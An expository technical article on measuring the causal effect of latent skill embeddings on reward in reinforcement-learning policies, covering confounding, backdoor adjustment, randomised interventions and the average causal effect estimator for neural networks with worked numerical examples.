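# Causal attribution of latent variables in learned policies: what the average effect of an embedding on reward can and cannot show

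## Policies with a latent input and the average effect of that input on reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions. A robot arm's policy, for instance, might take in joint angles and the position of a block and output motor torques. Engineers rarely write such rules themselves. A training algorithm adjusts the weights of a neural network by trial and error until its actions receive a high reward, a number that the environment supplies after every step. One complete run of the policy is a rollout, and its total reward is its return. Many systems discount the return by multiplying a reward i steps ahead by γ^i. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

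Some policies take both an observation and an embedding, a short vector of numbers that another network produces and no person has labelled. An embedding, usually written z, is one kind of latent variable, and a policy that takes one as input is called a latent-conditioned policy. Changing z can change the behaviour a great deal, and researchers often call its values "skills". Causal attribution is an attempt to measure what z contributes. An experimenter sets z to a chosen value, runs the policy many times, and compares the average return with the average under another value. Records of the policy's ordinary operation are a poor substitute, because whatever determined z in them usually affected the return as well.

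### An encoder, a policy and an inference network

A much-reused design comes from Hausman et al. (2018), in *Learning an Embedding Space for Transferable Robot Skills*, who wanted a single policy to cover several manipulation tasks and then to help with new ones. Hausman, Springenberg and colleagues, in *Learning Skill Embeddings for Transferable Robot Skills*, an earlier workshop version of the same work, set out the details. The system has three networks:

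- The encoder takes the identity of the task, as a list of zeros with a single one in it, and puts out the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution. The system draws z from that distribution. In the robot experiments z has three coordinates.
- The policy takes z together with the observation (34 numbers describing the arm, the block and the goal) and puts out a distribution over nine joint torques.
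- The inference network takes a short stretch of states and actions and predicts which z produced it.

At the start of each training episode the algorithm picks a task at random. It then trains the policy on more than the task's own reward. The quantity it maximises at each step is

r_task + α₂ log q(z | action, recent states) + α₃ H[π(action | state, z)],

with a further bonus, α₁ H[p(z | task)], for the encoder. Here q is the inference network's probability for the true z, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The term in q pays the policy for behaving in ways that reveal z, so that different embeddings lead to visibly different motions. The entropy terms keep both the actions and the embeddings varied. The weights are small, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, but they matter for anyone who later measures the effect of z. Because z appears inside the training reward, an embedding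 could raise that reward merely by being easy to recognise. The return to average is therefore the sum of r_task alone.

Two toy experiments show what the encoder learns. In one, a point mass earned the same reward at any of four goals. The version with on/off coordinates found routes to all four, while the Gaussian version found different routes to only two. In the other, the researchers gave the system four task identities, two of them for the same task, and the encoder learned nearly identical distributions of z for those two.

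He, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Zero-Shot Skill Composition and Simulation-to-Real Transfer by Learning Task Representations*, trained the same three networks with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, and transferred the result to a real Sawyer robot arm. They draw z once per rollout and hold it fixed throughout. Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022), in *Boosting Exploration in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Networks*, call the design TE-PPO, although Hausman and colleagues used a different algorithm, which learns from stored past rollouts.

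### How the task confounds the latent

In this design, the task has a causal effect on z, because the encoder computes z from the task. The latent z then affects the actions, and the actions affect the return. The task also affects the return directly, since it determines what earns reward and sometimes the physics too. For example, in one of the robot tasks of Hausman and colleagues a spring ties the block to the ground, and in another a wall stands in the way. The policy has no direct access to the task's identity, so z is its main source of information about such changes.

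The task is thus a confounder, a common cause of the latent z and the return. It creates what is known in causal inference as a backdoor path, which runs from z back up the arrow to the task, then down the direct arrow to the return, without passing through the actions. Because of this path, z and the return can vary together even if z has no influence on anything.

To say what "influence" means, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, treat the world as a set of mechanisms, one for each variable. An intervention, written do(z = a), replaces the mechanism for z with the constant a and leaves every other mechanism alone. Here that means unplugging the encoder and feeding the policy a, whatever the task. The average return R that results is the interventional expectation, E[R | do(z = a)], and the average effect of a as against b is

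E[R | do(z = a)] − E[R | do(z = b)].

(Kumar and colleagues subtract a baseline averaged over the possible values of the latent, instead of using one particular b.) The ordinary conditional average, E[R | z = a], is a different quantity because it is taken over the episodes in which the encoder produced a, and those episodes may differ from the rest in other ways.

A small example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose there are two equally frequent tasks and a latent z that is either 0 or 1. The reward is always 10 on the easy task and 2 on the hard one, regardless of z. The encoder produces z = 1 in 90% of easy episodes and 10% of hard ones.

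| Task | z | Share of all episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 45% | 10 |
| Easy | 0 | 5% | 10 |
| Hard | 1 | 5% | 2 |
| Hard | 0 | 45% | 2 |

Among the logged episodes with z = 1, nine in ten are easy, so their average return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. Among those with z = 0, the average is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The difference is 6.4, although the true effect of z is 0. An analyst who took this difference for the effect would wrongly conclude that z accounts for most of the gap between failure and success.

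If the logs record the task, backdoor adjustment repairs the error. The idea is to compare episodes only within a task, and then to average over tasks in their true proportions. Vo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula, which for this case becomes

E[R | do(z = a)] = Σ P(task) × E[R | z = a, task],

with the sum running over the tasks. Both values of z now give 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and the difference is 0, as it should be.

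The formula requires logged episodes for every combination of task and latent value in the sum. Statisticians call this requirement positivity or overlap, and they call the range of values and combinations that occurred the support. Suppose the encoder were deterministic, with z = 1 in every easy episode and z = 0 in every hard one. The raw difference would grow to 8, and to adjust for task we would need the return of easy episodes with z = 0, but there are none. The logs would then be equally consistent with the tasks differing by 8 and z having no effect, or with the tasks being equally rewarding and a change in z from 0 to 1 adding 8 to the return. Collecting more episodes from the same encoder would never show which explanation is correct.

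A Gaussian encoder is never strictly deterministic, but it can be so close that the difference doesn't matter. If two tasks have embedding distributions of equal spread whose centres are six standard deviations apart, the density at the centre of one is about 66 million times lower under the other. The entropy bonus in training discourages such separation, while the inference network's term rewards distinct behaviour for distinct embeddings. The duplicate-task experiment is a little discouraging, because the two tasks whose embedding distributions coincided were identical, so there was no confounding between them to remove.

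Confounding can reverse an apparent effect as well as exaggerate it. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where age affects both the choice of treatment and recovery. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. When the difference between the treatments is set at 0.2, the recorded recovery rate is 0% under treatment 0 and 25% under treatment 1. Yet treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, while treatment 1 would cure only 20%. Following the records would therefore mean choosing the worse treatment. Similarly, a latent that an encoder uses only for the hardest tasks could look harmful even if it helps in every one of them.

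### When the latent depends on the state

In many systems a second policy chooses z during the rollout. *Stochastic Neural Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Duan and Abbeel, 2017) trained a high-level manager network that takes the full state as input, selects one of K skills, and keeps it for a fixed number of steps. In *ASE* (2022), a method for animating physically simulated characters, the high-level policy picks a continuous z from the current state and a goal, and a frozen low-level policy turns z into movement. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses the same two levels.

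The state is now the confounder. If a high-level policy selects a gentle-push latent whenever the block is already close to the goal, rollouts with that latent will have high returns, but much of that return will be due to the block's position. Offline data can contain the same dependence between state and latent. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (2020) fits a distribution over skills given the current state because only some skills are worth trying in a given situation.

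Repeated choices complicate the adjustment, because a latent chosen early moves the block, the block's new position affects the next choice of latent, and both affect the return. Each choice should be adjusted only for the history that preceded it, an approach Bareinboim and colleagues develop as the sequential backdoor condition. Grouping rollouts by later states as well would remove part of the effect of the earlier latents, because those states carry it. The preceding history must also block every backdoor path between the choice and the reward. One can seldom be sure of that in a clinic, but the builders of a robot system are better placed because they know which inputs the high-level policy receives and can log them all.

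Support is the harder problem for these policies. When Hausman and colleagues transfer their system to a new task, they freeze the policy and train a network that computes z directly from the state, so each state has exactly one latent and the logs contain no comparison between latents in the same state. Even with a random high-level policy, few rollouts keep the same latent throughout. If the policy picks a given latent with probability 0.1 at each of five decisions, only one rollout in 100,000 will use that latent every time. *ASE* is an exception at the start of training, when its high-level policy samples skills almost uniformly, whatever the state. Logs from that period are close to a randomised experiment, but this stops being true as the high-level policy improves and its choices narrow.

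### Assigning the latent at random

An experimenter who can run the policy can intervene on its latent input directly, which is much better than adjusting logged data. The latent input is an array of numbers passed to a network, so a line of code can overwrite it. Vo and colleagues regard an intervention on an agent's state, by contrast, as infeasible in practice, because nobody can simply place the agent in an arbitrary state.

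So the experimenter chooses z with a random number generator, independently of the task and the state. This removes the arrow into z and every backdoor path, including those through unrecorded confounders. The difference between the average returns is then an unbiased estimate of the effect. Ronald Fisher introduced randomisation into agricultural trials for this reason. Bareinboim and colleagues recount that farmers tended to apply pesticide to their best land, so the yields of treated fields were poor evidence of the pesticide's effect. In the two-task example, randomisation would give each value of z an even mix of easy and hard episodes, and both averages would be near 6.

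He et al. build a comparison of this sort into the controller itself. At each decision, they copy the real robot's state into a simulator, draw 15 candidate embeddings from the distribution pooled over all training tasks, and run the frozen policy with each candidate for four steps. The robot then executes the candidate with the highest simulated reward for two steps, and the process repeats. Since all 15 candidates start from the same state, that state cannot explain the differences in their simulated reward. But the controller chooses which latents to execute based on the state, so a log of the executed latents is as confounded as any other log.

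An effect measured in simulation may differ on a physical robot because friction and contact forces are hard to model. A latent that helps the policy push a block well in simulation may help less on a real table.

### Which effect, and how many rollouts

Randomisation removes the confounding but leaves the experimenter to decide what to estimate, and different decisions can give different answers from the same policy.

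The average effect of a latent depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose that z = 1 adds 3 to the return in an easy task and subtracts 3 in a hard one. If the tasks are equally frequent, the average effect is 0. If four episodes in five are easy, it is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. Both figures are correct, but they don't show that the latent matters in both tasks and in opposite directions. Showing this requires the effect within each task, E[R | do(z = a), task] − E[R | do(z = b), task]. The overall effect is the average of these, weighted by how often each task occurs. Real embeddings also behave differently from task to task. Hausman and colleagues pre-trained a policy on pushing a block and on lifting it, then used it for a new task, moving the block around an L-shaped wall. They found a usable embedding among the lifting behaviours, because many of the lifting solutions pressed the block against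 the side of its container to scoop it up. Measuring the embedding's effect only in the lifting task would not have shown that it could be used this way.

Setting a single coordinate, do(z₁ = a), instead of the whole embedding requires choosing values for the other coordinates. The experimenter can fix them at their means, draw them from the encoder's distribution, or leave them as the encoder set them, and the estimate may depend on this choice. Suppose a policy succeeds only when z₁ and z₂ have the same sign, and z₂ is positive half the time. The policy then succeeds in half the rollouts whether z₁ is set positive or negative, so the average effect of z₁ is 0. Yet changing the whole embedding can raise the success rate from 0 to 100%. The effect of one coordinate also depends on how the coordinate axes are oriented in the embedding space. In *ASE*, the low-level policy was trained only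 on latents of length 1, so raising z₁ alone produces a latent outside that set, and restoring the length means shrinking the other coordinates.

The choice of values raises the problem of support again, in a new form. A simulator returns a reward for any z, so every value can be tested, but the policy may never have received that z in training, or may have received it only in another task. A value halfway between two tasks' distributions, or a lifting embedding in a pushing task, can trigger behaviour that training never shaped. The estimate then correctly describes how the network responds to an unfamiliar input, but it may reveal little about the effect of z when the encoder supplies it. Drawing values from the encoder's own distribution for the task avoids most of this problem, but it tests a narrower range.

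The experimenter must also choose how long to hold the latent and over how many steps to count the reward. He et al. found that the second choice had a significant effect on performance. Each of their latents completes only part of a task, so a long simulated run penalises a latent that is useful now but not later. They therefore simulate at most twice as many steps as the robot will execute.

Finally, the number of rollouts matters because returns vary even for a fixed z, since the policy samples its actions and starting states differ. Suppose we compare two values of z, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. By a bound in Bareinboim and colleagues, the chance that the worse value has the higher sample average is at most exp(−NΔ²/8), where N is the total number of rollouts, split equally, and Δ is the true gap. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 2,400 rollouts for a gap of 0.1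 and about 9,600 for a gap of 0.05. The bound allows for very noisy returns, so many policies will need fewer rollouts, but halving the gap generally quadruples the number needed.

Careful design can reduce this considerably. Suppose an experimenter in the two-task example picks both the task and z at random, with 100 rollouts for each value of z. The true difference is 0, but the estimate has a standard error of about 0.57 because one group will tend to contain a few more easy episodes than the other. Running each task equally often under both values removes that source of error. In a simulator, the experimenter can also reuse the same starting states for every value of z, so that no value gets easier block positions than another.

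## The average causal effect estimator for neural networks

Measuring an average return takes many rollouts, because the policy's network affects reward only through the environment. When a network computes the outcome directly, an experimenter can estimate the average from the network's function. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, showed how to do this for a single input and a single output of a trained network. Several later papers adopt their definitions, and Kumar and colleagues adapted the method to the return of a policy, keeping only its first-order terms.

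### From a network to a causal model

A feedforward network has the form of a causal model because each unit has its own mechanism, a fixed function of the units in the layer below. Chattopadhyay and colleagues substitute these functions into one another to eliminate the hidden layers. For example, if h = 2x₁ + x₂ and y = h², then y = (2x₁ + x₂)². The reduced model consists of a single function, y = f(x₁, …, xₖ), and whatever outside causes produce the inputs.

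*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes networks in the same way and adds that a given input and a given intervention always produce the same output. An "average" causal effect in a network is therefore an average over inputs.

### The formula and its baseline

The average causal effect (ACE) of setting xᵢ to a is

ACE(xᵢ = a) = E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] − baseline.

The first term is the interventional expectation of the network's output, averaged over the other inputs. For the baseline, Chattopadhyay and colleagues average this expectation over values of xᵢ drawn uniformly between its lowest and highest values. A positive ACE means that setting xᵢ to a produces a higher output, on average, than setting it to a value drawn uniformly from that range.

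If y = 3x₁ + x₂, where x₁ ranges from 0 to 4 and x₂ averages 1, then the interventional expectation of y when x₁ is set to a is 3a + 1. The baseline is the average of this expectation over the range of x₁, which is 7, so the ACE of x₁ is 3a − 6. It rises from −6 at a = 0 to 6 at a = 4. If an input has no influence on the average output, the expectation always equals the baseline and the ACE is 0 at every value of the input.

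A simpler baseline would be the output at some fixed value, such as xᵢ = 0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reject this because the effect would then depend on the zero point of the input's scale. Suppose two networks make identical predictions from the temperature, one taking it in degrees Celsius and the other in kelvins. Zero is the freezing point of water for the first network and absolute zero for the second, so the same temperature would have a different effect in each. A baseline averaged over the input's whole range avoids this, because the range shifts with the scale.

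This argument is against using a fixed number as the reference, but it allows a fixed state of the world, such as the freezing point, which is the same temperature on either scale. Chattopadhyay and colleagues allow a meaningful reference value where domain knowledge supplies one. In *Neural Networks Decoded*, Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024) return to a predetermined value, which they intend as a neutral point. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) uses the network's mean prediction over the data.

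The uniform baseline also depends on an arbitrary choice of range. If x₁ in the example could go up to 10 instead of 4, the baseline would rise from 7 to 16, and the ACE at a = 4 would fall from +6 to −3. The difference in ACE between any two values of a would stay the same, so these differences are safer to report than the sign of a single ACE. *FlyHack* (2026), which tests attribution methods on a vision model constrained by a map of neural wiring, reaches a similar conclusion by experiment. The methods ranked the important connections highly under every baseline tried, but effect sizes were meaningful only for the intervention each score was built to match.

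### Estimating the average without running every case

The obvious way to compute E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] is to set xᵢ to a in every training example, run the network and average the outputs. Repeating this for different values of a gives a curve that statisticians call partial dependence. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) formally defines it as the expectation of the network's output f over the marginal distribution of the other inputs, and uses it to constrain networks during training. The drawback is that each value of a requires running the network on the whole dataset, and with many inputs a smaller sample gives a noisy estimate.

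Chattopadhyay and colleagues use an approximation instead. Let μ be the vector of average inputs under the intervention. Near μ, a smooth function is close to its second-order Taylor expansion,

f(x) ≈ f(μ) + ∇f(μ)ᵀ(x − μ) + ½ (x − μ)ᵀ H (x − μ),

where ∇f(μ) holds the slopes of f at μ and H, the Hessian, holds its second derivatives. Now average both sides. The first term is a constant. The second vanishes because x − μ averages 0. In the third, each product (xⱼ − μⱼ)(xₗ − μₗ) averages to the covariance of xⱼ and xₗ. With C for the table of covariances, this leaves

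E[y | do(xᵢ = a)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(HC),

where Tr(HC), the trace, is the sum of every second derivative times the matching covariance.

Both μ and C describe the inputs under the intervention, but the training data were collected without it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore assume that inputs may share a cause but do not cause one another. In a photograph, for example, the lighting affects neighbouring pixels together, but painting over one pixel doesn't change the others. Under this assumption, setting xᵢ doesn't change the distribution of the other inputs, so their means and covariances can be estimated from the data. Only the entries for xᵢ change, with its mean set to a and its variance and covariances set to 0.

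The coordinates of an embedding fit the assumption well because, in the design of Hausman and colleagues, the task influences all of them but no coordinate influences another.

For y = x₁ + x₂x₃, where x₂ and x₃ average 0 and have a covariance of 0.5, the formula gives a + 0.5, which is exact. But it can also fail badly. If y = x₁x₂⁴ and x₂ follows a standard normal distribution, the true expectation is 3a but the estimate is 0, because the second derivatives are 0 at the mean and the formula ignores higher ones. Rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, cause a related problem. A network made only of ReLUs is linear between its kinks, so H is 0 there and the trace term is too. For example, let y = max(0, x₁ + x₂), with x₂ equal to 1 or −1 equally often. Raising x₁ from −1 to −0.5 raises the average output from 0 to 0.25, but the estimate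 is 0 at both points. The derivation assumes smooth units, but the first test in the 2019 paper, on measurements of iris flowers, used a ReLU network.

A shared cause also makes inputs vary together, which brings back the problem of support. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal in all the training data, then x₁ = 1 with x₂ = −1 lies outside it. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, showed that partial dependence can become unreliable for this reason. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the unusual behaviour that such inputs can elicit among the unsolved problems of perturbation methods. Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects, adds up the effects of small changes in x₁, each measured only on cases where x₁ was already close to the value in question. This keeps the inputs realistic but provides less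 information about large interventions. The uniform baseline relies more on unrealistic inputs, because it gives rare extreme values as much weight as common ones.

The Hessian of a network with 784 inputs has over 600,000 entries. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid computing them by splitting C into separate directions and measuring the curvature of f along each direction v from three points,

[f(μ + εv) + f(μ − εv) − 2f(μ)] / ε²,

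with a very small ε. On a network with four hidden layers that classified handwritten digits, this cut the time per computation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04.

To get a whole curve, they compute the expectation at evenly spaced values of a and fit a polynomial, which they call a causal regressor. A Bayesian procedure chooses its degree. Integrating the polynomial over the range gives the baseline, and evaluating it at a new value of a takes almost no computation. The variance of the fit, which they treat as a measure of confidence, measures how well the polynomial fits the averages. It can be tiny even if individual cases respond in opposite directions.

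### Networks whose outputs become inputs

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state forward. Unrolled over time, it is a deep feedforward network, so the method above still applies if all the inputs come from outside. In many prediction tasks, though, the output at one step becomes the input at the next. Changing an early input then changes later ones, so the means and covariances in the training data are no longer the right ones to use.

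Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore generate new data. They set the chosen input to a in every training sequence, run the network forward from that point, feeding its outputs back in, and compute μ and C from the altered sequences. The Taylor formula then works as before. To save time, they look back only as far as earlier inputs still affect the output.

A policy is in a similar loop because its actions change its next observations. This loop passes through the environment, so generating the altered sequences requires a simulator or a robot as well as the network. That removes much of the saving over ordinary rollouts.

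### The tests of 2019

Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran a simulated test in which the correct answer was partly known in advance. They generated sequences of 10 to 15 numbers in two classes. The first three numbers were close to 1 in one class and close to −1 in the other, and the rest were close to 0 in both. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small recurrent network, learned to tell the classes apart with 98.94% accuracy.

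The ACE was positive for the first two inputs and 0 for the third. Integrated gradients, which averages the output's slope along a path from a reference input to the actual one, attributed the output to all three. To check which result was correct, the researchers replaced each input in turn with noise centred on 0 and ran a million test sequences. Replacing the first input changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. The network made no use of the third input, as the ACE had indicated, even though that input was just as informative about the class as the first.

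The estimator did less well on the relative sizes of the effects. The second input had an ACE of about 0.7 and the first only 0.48, although replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, some 200 times as many as replacing the second. The two measures need not agree, because an output can change a lot without crossing the threshold between classes. The 1,956 changes were still only 0.2% of all predictions. When several inputs carry the same information, replacing one of them seldom changes a prediction, so small individual effects are compatible with a large joint effect.

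The second test used flight records published by NASA and a recurrent network trained to predict a plane's trajectory. On one flight, a slippery runway had kept the pilot from braking in time. The researchers found that acceleration, pitch and roll up to seven seconds earlier had strong effects on the predicted sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. This agreed with the report from the flight data recorder, and a normal flight showed no such pattern. But two flights are a small sample, and a pattern that fits a known explanation is weaker evidence than the replacement test on the GRU.

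The third test is the closest to the problem of latents in a policy because its inputs were latent variables. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few latents and reconstructs them, on handwritten digits. The autoencoder had ten on/off latents for the digit's identity and ten continuous ones for everything else. They fixed the digit, varied one continuous latent from −3 to 3 and measured the ACE on every pixel of the output. In both the ACEs and the decoded images, one latent visibly controlled the digit's rotation, another controlled its scale, and the other eight had no discernible effect.

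This was easier than measuring a skill embedding for several reasons. The continuous latents were independent by design, so the researchers could sample them directly and needed no Taylor approximation. The decoder had also been trained on such combinations of latent values. Most importantly, an image has hundreds of pixels, and the pattern of effects across them made "rotation" recognisable, whereas a return is a single number. If the researchers had measured only the image's average brightness, the rotation latent might have shown almost no effect.

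### What the average hides

Suppose a network computes y = x₁x₂ from two independent inputs. Then E[y | do(x₁ = a)] = a × E[x₂]. If x₂ averages 0, this expectation is 0 for every a. The baseline is also 0, so the ACE of x₁ is 0 at every value. But x₁ can still affect y in every case. For example, if x₂ is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, raising x₁ by 1 raises y by 1 in half the cases and lowers it by 1 in the rest.

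If x₂ averages 1 instead, the expectation is a, and the ACE is a minus the midpoint of x₁'s range. The network is unchanged, and only the distribution of its other input is different. The Taylor formula is exact for this function, so it does not cause the problem. Accumulated local effects would not help either, because the local changes cancel in the same way. The policy that succeeds only when z₁ and z₂ have the same sign is similar to this example, because a product is positive exactly when its factors have the same sign.

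Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a product, y = ab, to argue for averaging. Starting from a reference point of a = 2 and b = 2, integrated gradients assigns a = 3 an attribution of about 3.5 when b is 5 and about 51 when b is 100. They call this misleading, since a has the same value both times, whereas the ACE of a = 3 doesn't depend on b. But raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100, so the larger attribution is reasonable for that particular case. The ACE describes the average case, and no single number can describe both when inputs interact.

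One remedy is to plot a separate curve of the output against *a* for each training example before averaging. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) explains that if the slopes differ, the effect of the input depends on the other inputs. In the product example, half the curves slope up and half slope down, so their average is flat. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reduces this spread to one number per input. Keeping the individual curves takes little extra computation when the average is computed directly, because that already requires the individual outputs, but the Taylor shortcut never computes them.

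Another remedy is to measure how much of the variance in the output each input accounts for, as Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) do in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*. When the inputs are independent, their measure divides the variance due to an interaction equally among the inputs involved, following the Shapley rule from game theory. If both factors of the product average 0, all the variance comes from their interaction, and each receives half. If x₂ averages 1 instead, and both inputs have a variance of 1, x₁ receives three quarters and x₂ one quarter. The measure gives x₁ credit in both cases, but it cannot show the direction of an effect. Variance has no sign, so an input that always lowers the output scores the same as one that always raises it.

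Neither remedy fully explains how inputs work together. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that when the parts of a network don't combine linearly, a full explanation requires intervening on every subset of the parts, and n parts have 2ⁿ subsets. An experimenter could test all 8 subsets of the three coordinates in Hausman and colleagues' embedding, but 20 coordinates would have over a million.

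### An effect on the output, not on the world

The ACE describes an input's effect on the network's output, which may be quite different from the effect of the corresponding quantity in the world. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that predicts body mass index. If the training data contain only keen runners, who eat a lot and stay slim, the network may learn that eating more lowers body mass. The ACE of calories on the prediction would then be negative, which would correctly describe the network but not how eating more affects body mass.

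More flexible models have the same problem. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, simulated graduates' salaries so that parental income, with school funding held fixed, lowered the salary. A random forest, a standard prediction method, learned that it raised the salary. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) splits such errors into the model's systematic bias and the variance from retraining it. Running the same trained network on more examples would not reduce either kind of error.

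The narrower question has the great advantage that no hidden confounder can confound the effect of an input on the output. As Kancheti and colleagues observe, every direct cause of the network's output is one of its inputs, and the experimenter can see them all. The ACE also has a clear definition, whereas *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it as an open question whether attribution methods in general estimate any definite causal quantity.

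For a policy, the advantage applies only to effects on the action. An ACE might show, without confounding, that z₁ raises the torque at the elbow. Whether more torque increases the reward depends on the task and the physics, which are not part of the network.

### When inputs do cause one another

The assumption that inputs don't cause one another often fails outside images. In the simulation of Loftus and colleagues, parental income P also raises school funding F. The average salary is F − P², and F averages 2P³. Raising P from 0 to 1 lowers the salary by 1 directly and raises it by 2 through school funding, for a total effect of +1. Someone who overwrites P in the data and leaves F alone will find only the direct effect of −1. Loftus and colleagues prove in general that partial dependence is the direct effect, so the estimate of Chattopadhyay and colleagues is too.

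*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) defines both parts for a network. Let x* be the input's baseline value, x its new value, and Z the other inputs it affects.

- The average direct effect compares x with x* while Z keeps the values it would have under x*.
- The average indirect effect keeps the input at x* and compares the values that Z would have under x with those it would have under x*.

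In an ordinary network, the indirect effect is always 0, because no connection runs from one input to another. Reddy and colleagues added such connections, following a causal graph that the user supplies, and trained them along with the rest of the network. They compared the estimated total effects with the true ones on four datasets. The table gives the root mean squared error (lower is better).

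| Dataset | Reddy and colleagues | Chattopadhyay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Car mileage | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Lung cancer | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Proteins | 0.22 | 0.71 |

The gain is clearest for the proteins. For lung cancer, the new method's error varied so much between runs (a spread of 0.33) that its advantage is uncertain. For indirect effects alone, the researchers compared their method only with a causal version of Shapley values, and the errors were almost the same (1.67 and 1.72).

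Reddy and colleagues' method allows causal links between inputs, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues' method does not, but it assumes there are no hidden common causes, which the earlier method allows. When inputs interact, the total effect is also not generally the sum of the direct and indirect effects, although Reddy and colleagues describe it that way. For example, if y = xZ, where Z copies x, and we compare x = 1 with x* = 0, the total effect is 1 because x and Z both change. The direct effect is 0 because Z stays at 0, and the indirect effect is 0 because x stays at 0.

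The distinction between direct and total effects matters when a high-level policy chooses latents repeatedly, because an early latent then influences the later ones. The direct effect of the early latent would be its effect with the later latents held at the values they would have taken under the baseline. The total effect would also include its influence through the later latents. The distinction isn't needed for the coordinates of an embedding drawn once per rollout.

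Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, measured how ignoring links between inputs can distort causal attribution. They look for the causes of individual predictions instead of average effects. They define a cause as a smallest set of inputs whose change would have altered the prediction, possibly with some other inputs held at their actual values. This definition handles interactions well. For example, if a prediction is positive exactly when two yes/no inputs agree, each input counts as a cause in every case. In a case study on a US food-assistance programme, treating the inputs as independent more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the causal model of the inputs. The method takes that causal model as given and works only with yes/no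 variables, up to 28 of them in the main experiments.

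## Measuring skill-embedding coordinates in a multi-task robot policy

Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed their estimator for networks that compute their outcome directly. Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022) applied it to a policy with a skill embedding in *Rethinking Learning Dynamics in RL Using Adversarial Networks*, a workshop paper they later revised and retitled. They trained the policy on several tasks at once, then estimated how much each coordinate of the embedding contributed to the return on each task. Because the embedding has only four coordinates and the agent moves around a plane in two of the three environments, they could also change a coordinate and plot where the agent went. The plots provide a check on the estimates, which they contradict in places.

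### Training with an adversarial encoder

Kumar and colleagues keep the three networks of TE-PPO, add an adversarial phase to the training and call the result ATE-PPO. Many adversarial methods train a second agent to interfere with the first, but here the same encoder serves both purposes, and training alternates between two phases:

- In the adversarial phase, the policy's weights stay fixed while the encoder learns to produce embeddings that lower the return.
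- In the protagonist phase, the encoder and the policy learn together to raise the return.

The quantity that the encoder minimises in the adversarial phase is

Q − α [H(z) − H(z | task)],

where Q is the discounted return with its entropy bonuses. The bracket is the mutual information between the embedding and the task, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. In their verbal description, Kumar and colleagues have the adversary minimise this information. The formula does the opposite, because the minus sign means that more information gives a lower total. The formula is a better match for their name for the result, the "Worst Faithful Embedding", which suggests an embedding that still identifies the task but makes the policy fail at it.

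The sign matters when measuring the effect of z. With two equally frequent tasks, the mutual information reaches its maximum of one bit only if their embeddings never overlap. Training that rewards high mutual information therefore tends to open gaps between tasks in the embedding space, and an embedding averaged over tasks can lie in one of those gaps.

Kumar and colleagues also argue that training for the worst case removes spurious correlations between skills. This training doesn't remove the confounding by task, because the encoder still computes z from the task in both phases. The adversarial phase may, however, widen the support of z by exposing the policy to embeddings that an ordinary encoder wouldn't produce.

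### A first-order estimate of the return

The outcome is the average return on one task, so every task has its own set of estimates. Let f(z) be that average return when the policy receives the embedding z, and let μ be the mean embedding. Kumar and colleagues expand f around μ, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues do, but they drop the second-order term, which leaves

E[R | do(zᵢ = a)] ≈ f(μ with zᵢ set to a).

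The experimenter takes the mean embedding, replaces one coordinate with a value *a*, runs the policy with that single embedding, and averages the return. Repeating this for different values of *a* and subtracting the baseline gives the ACE curve.

Second derivatives are hard to obtain because a simulator is generally not differentiable, which is the reason for stopping at first order. Chattopadhyay and colleagues estimate curvature from three function values without differentiating, but this works only if the values are nearly exact. Average returns are noisy, and the three-point formula divides the noise by the square of the step size, ε. If each average has a standard error of 1 and ε is 0.1, the curvature estimate will have a standard error of about 245. A larger step would reduce the noise but average the curvature over a wider interval.

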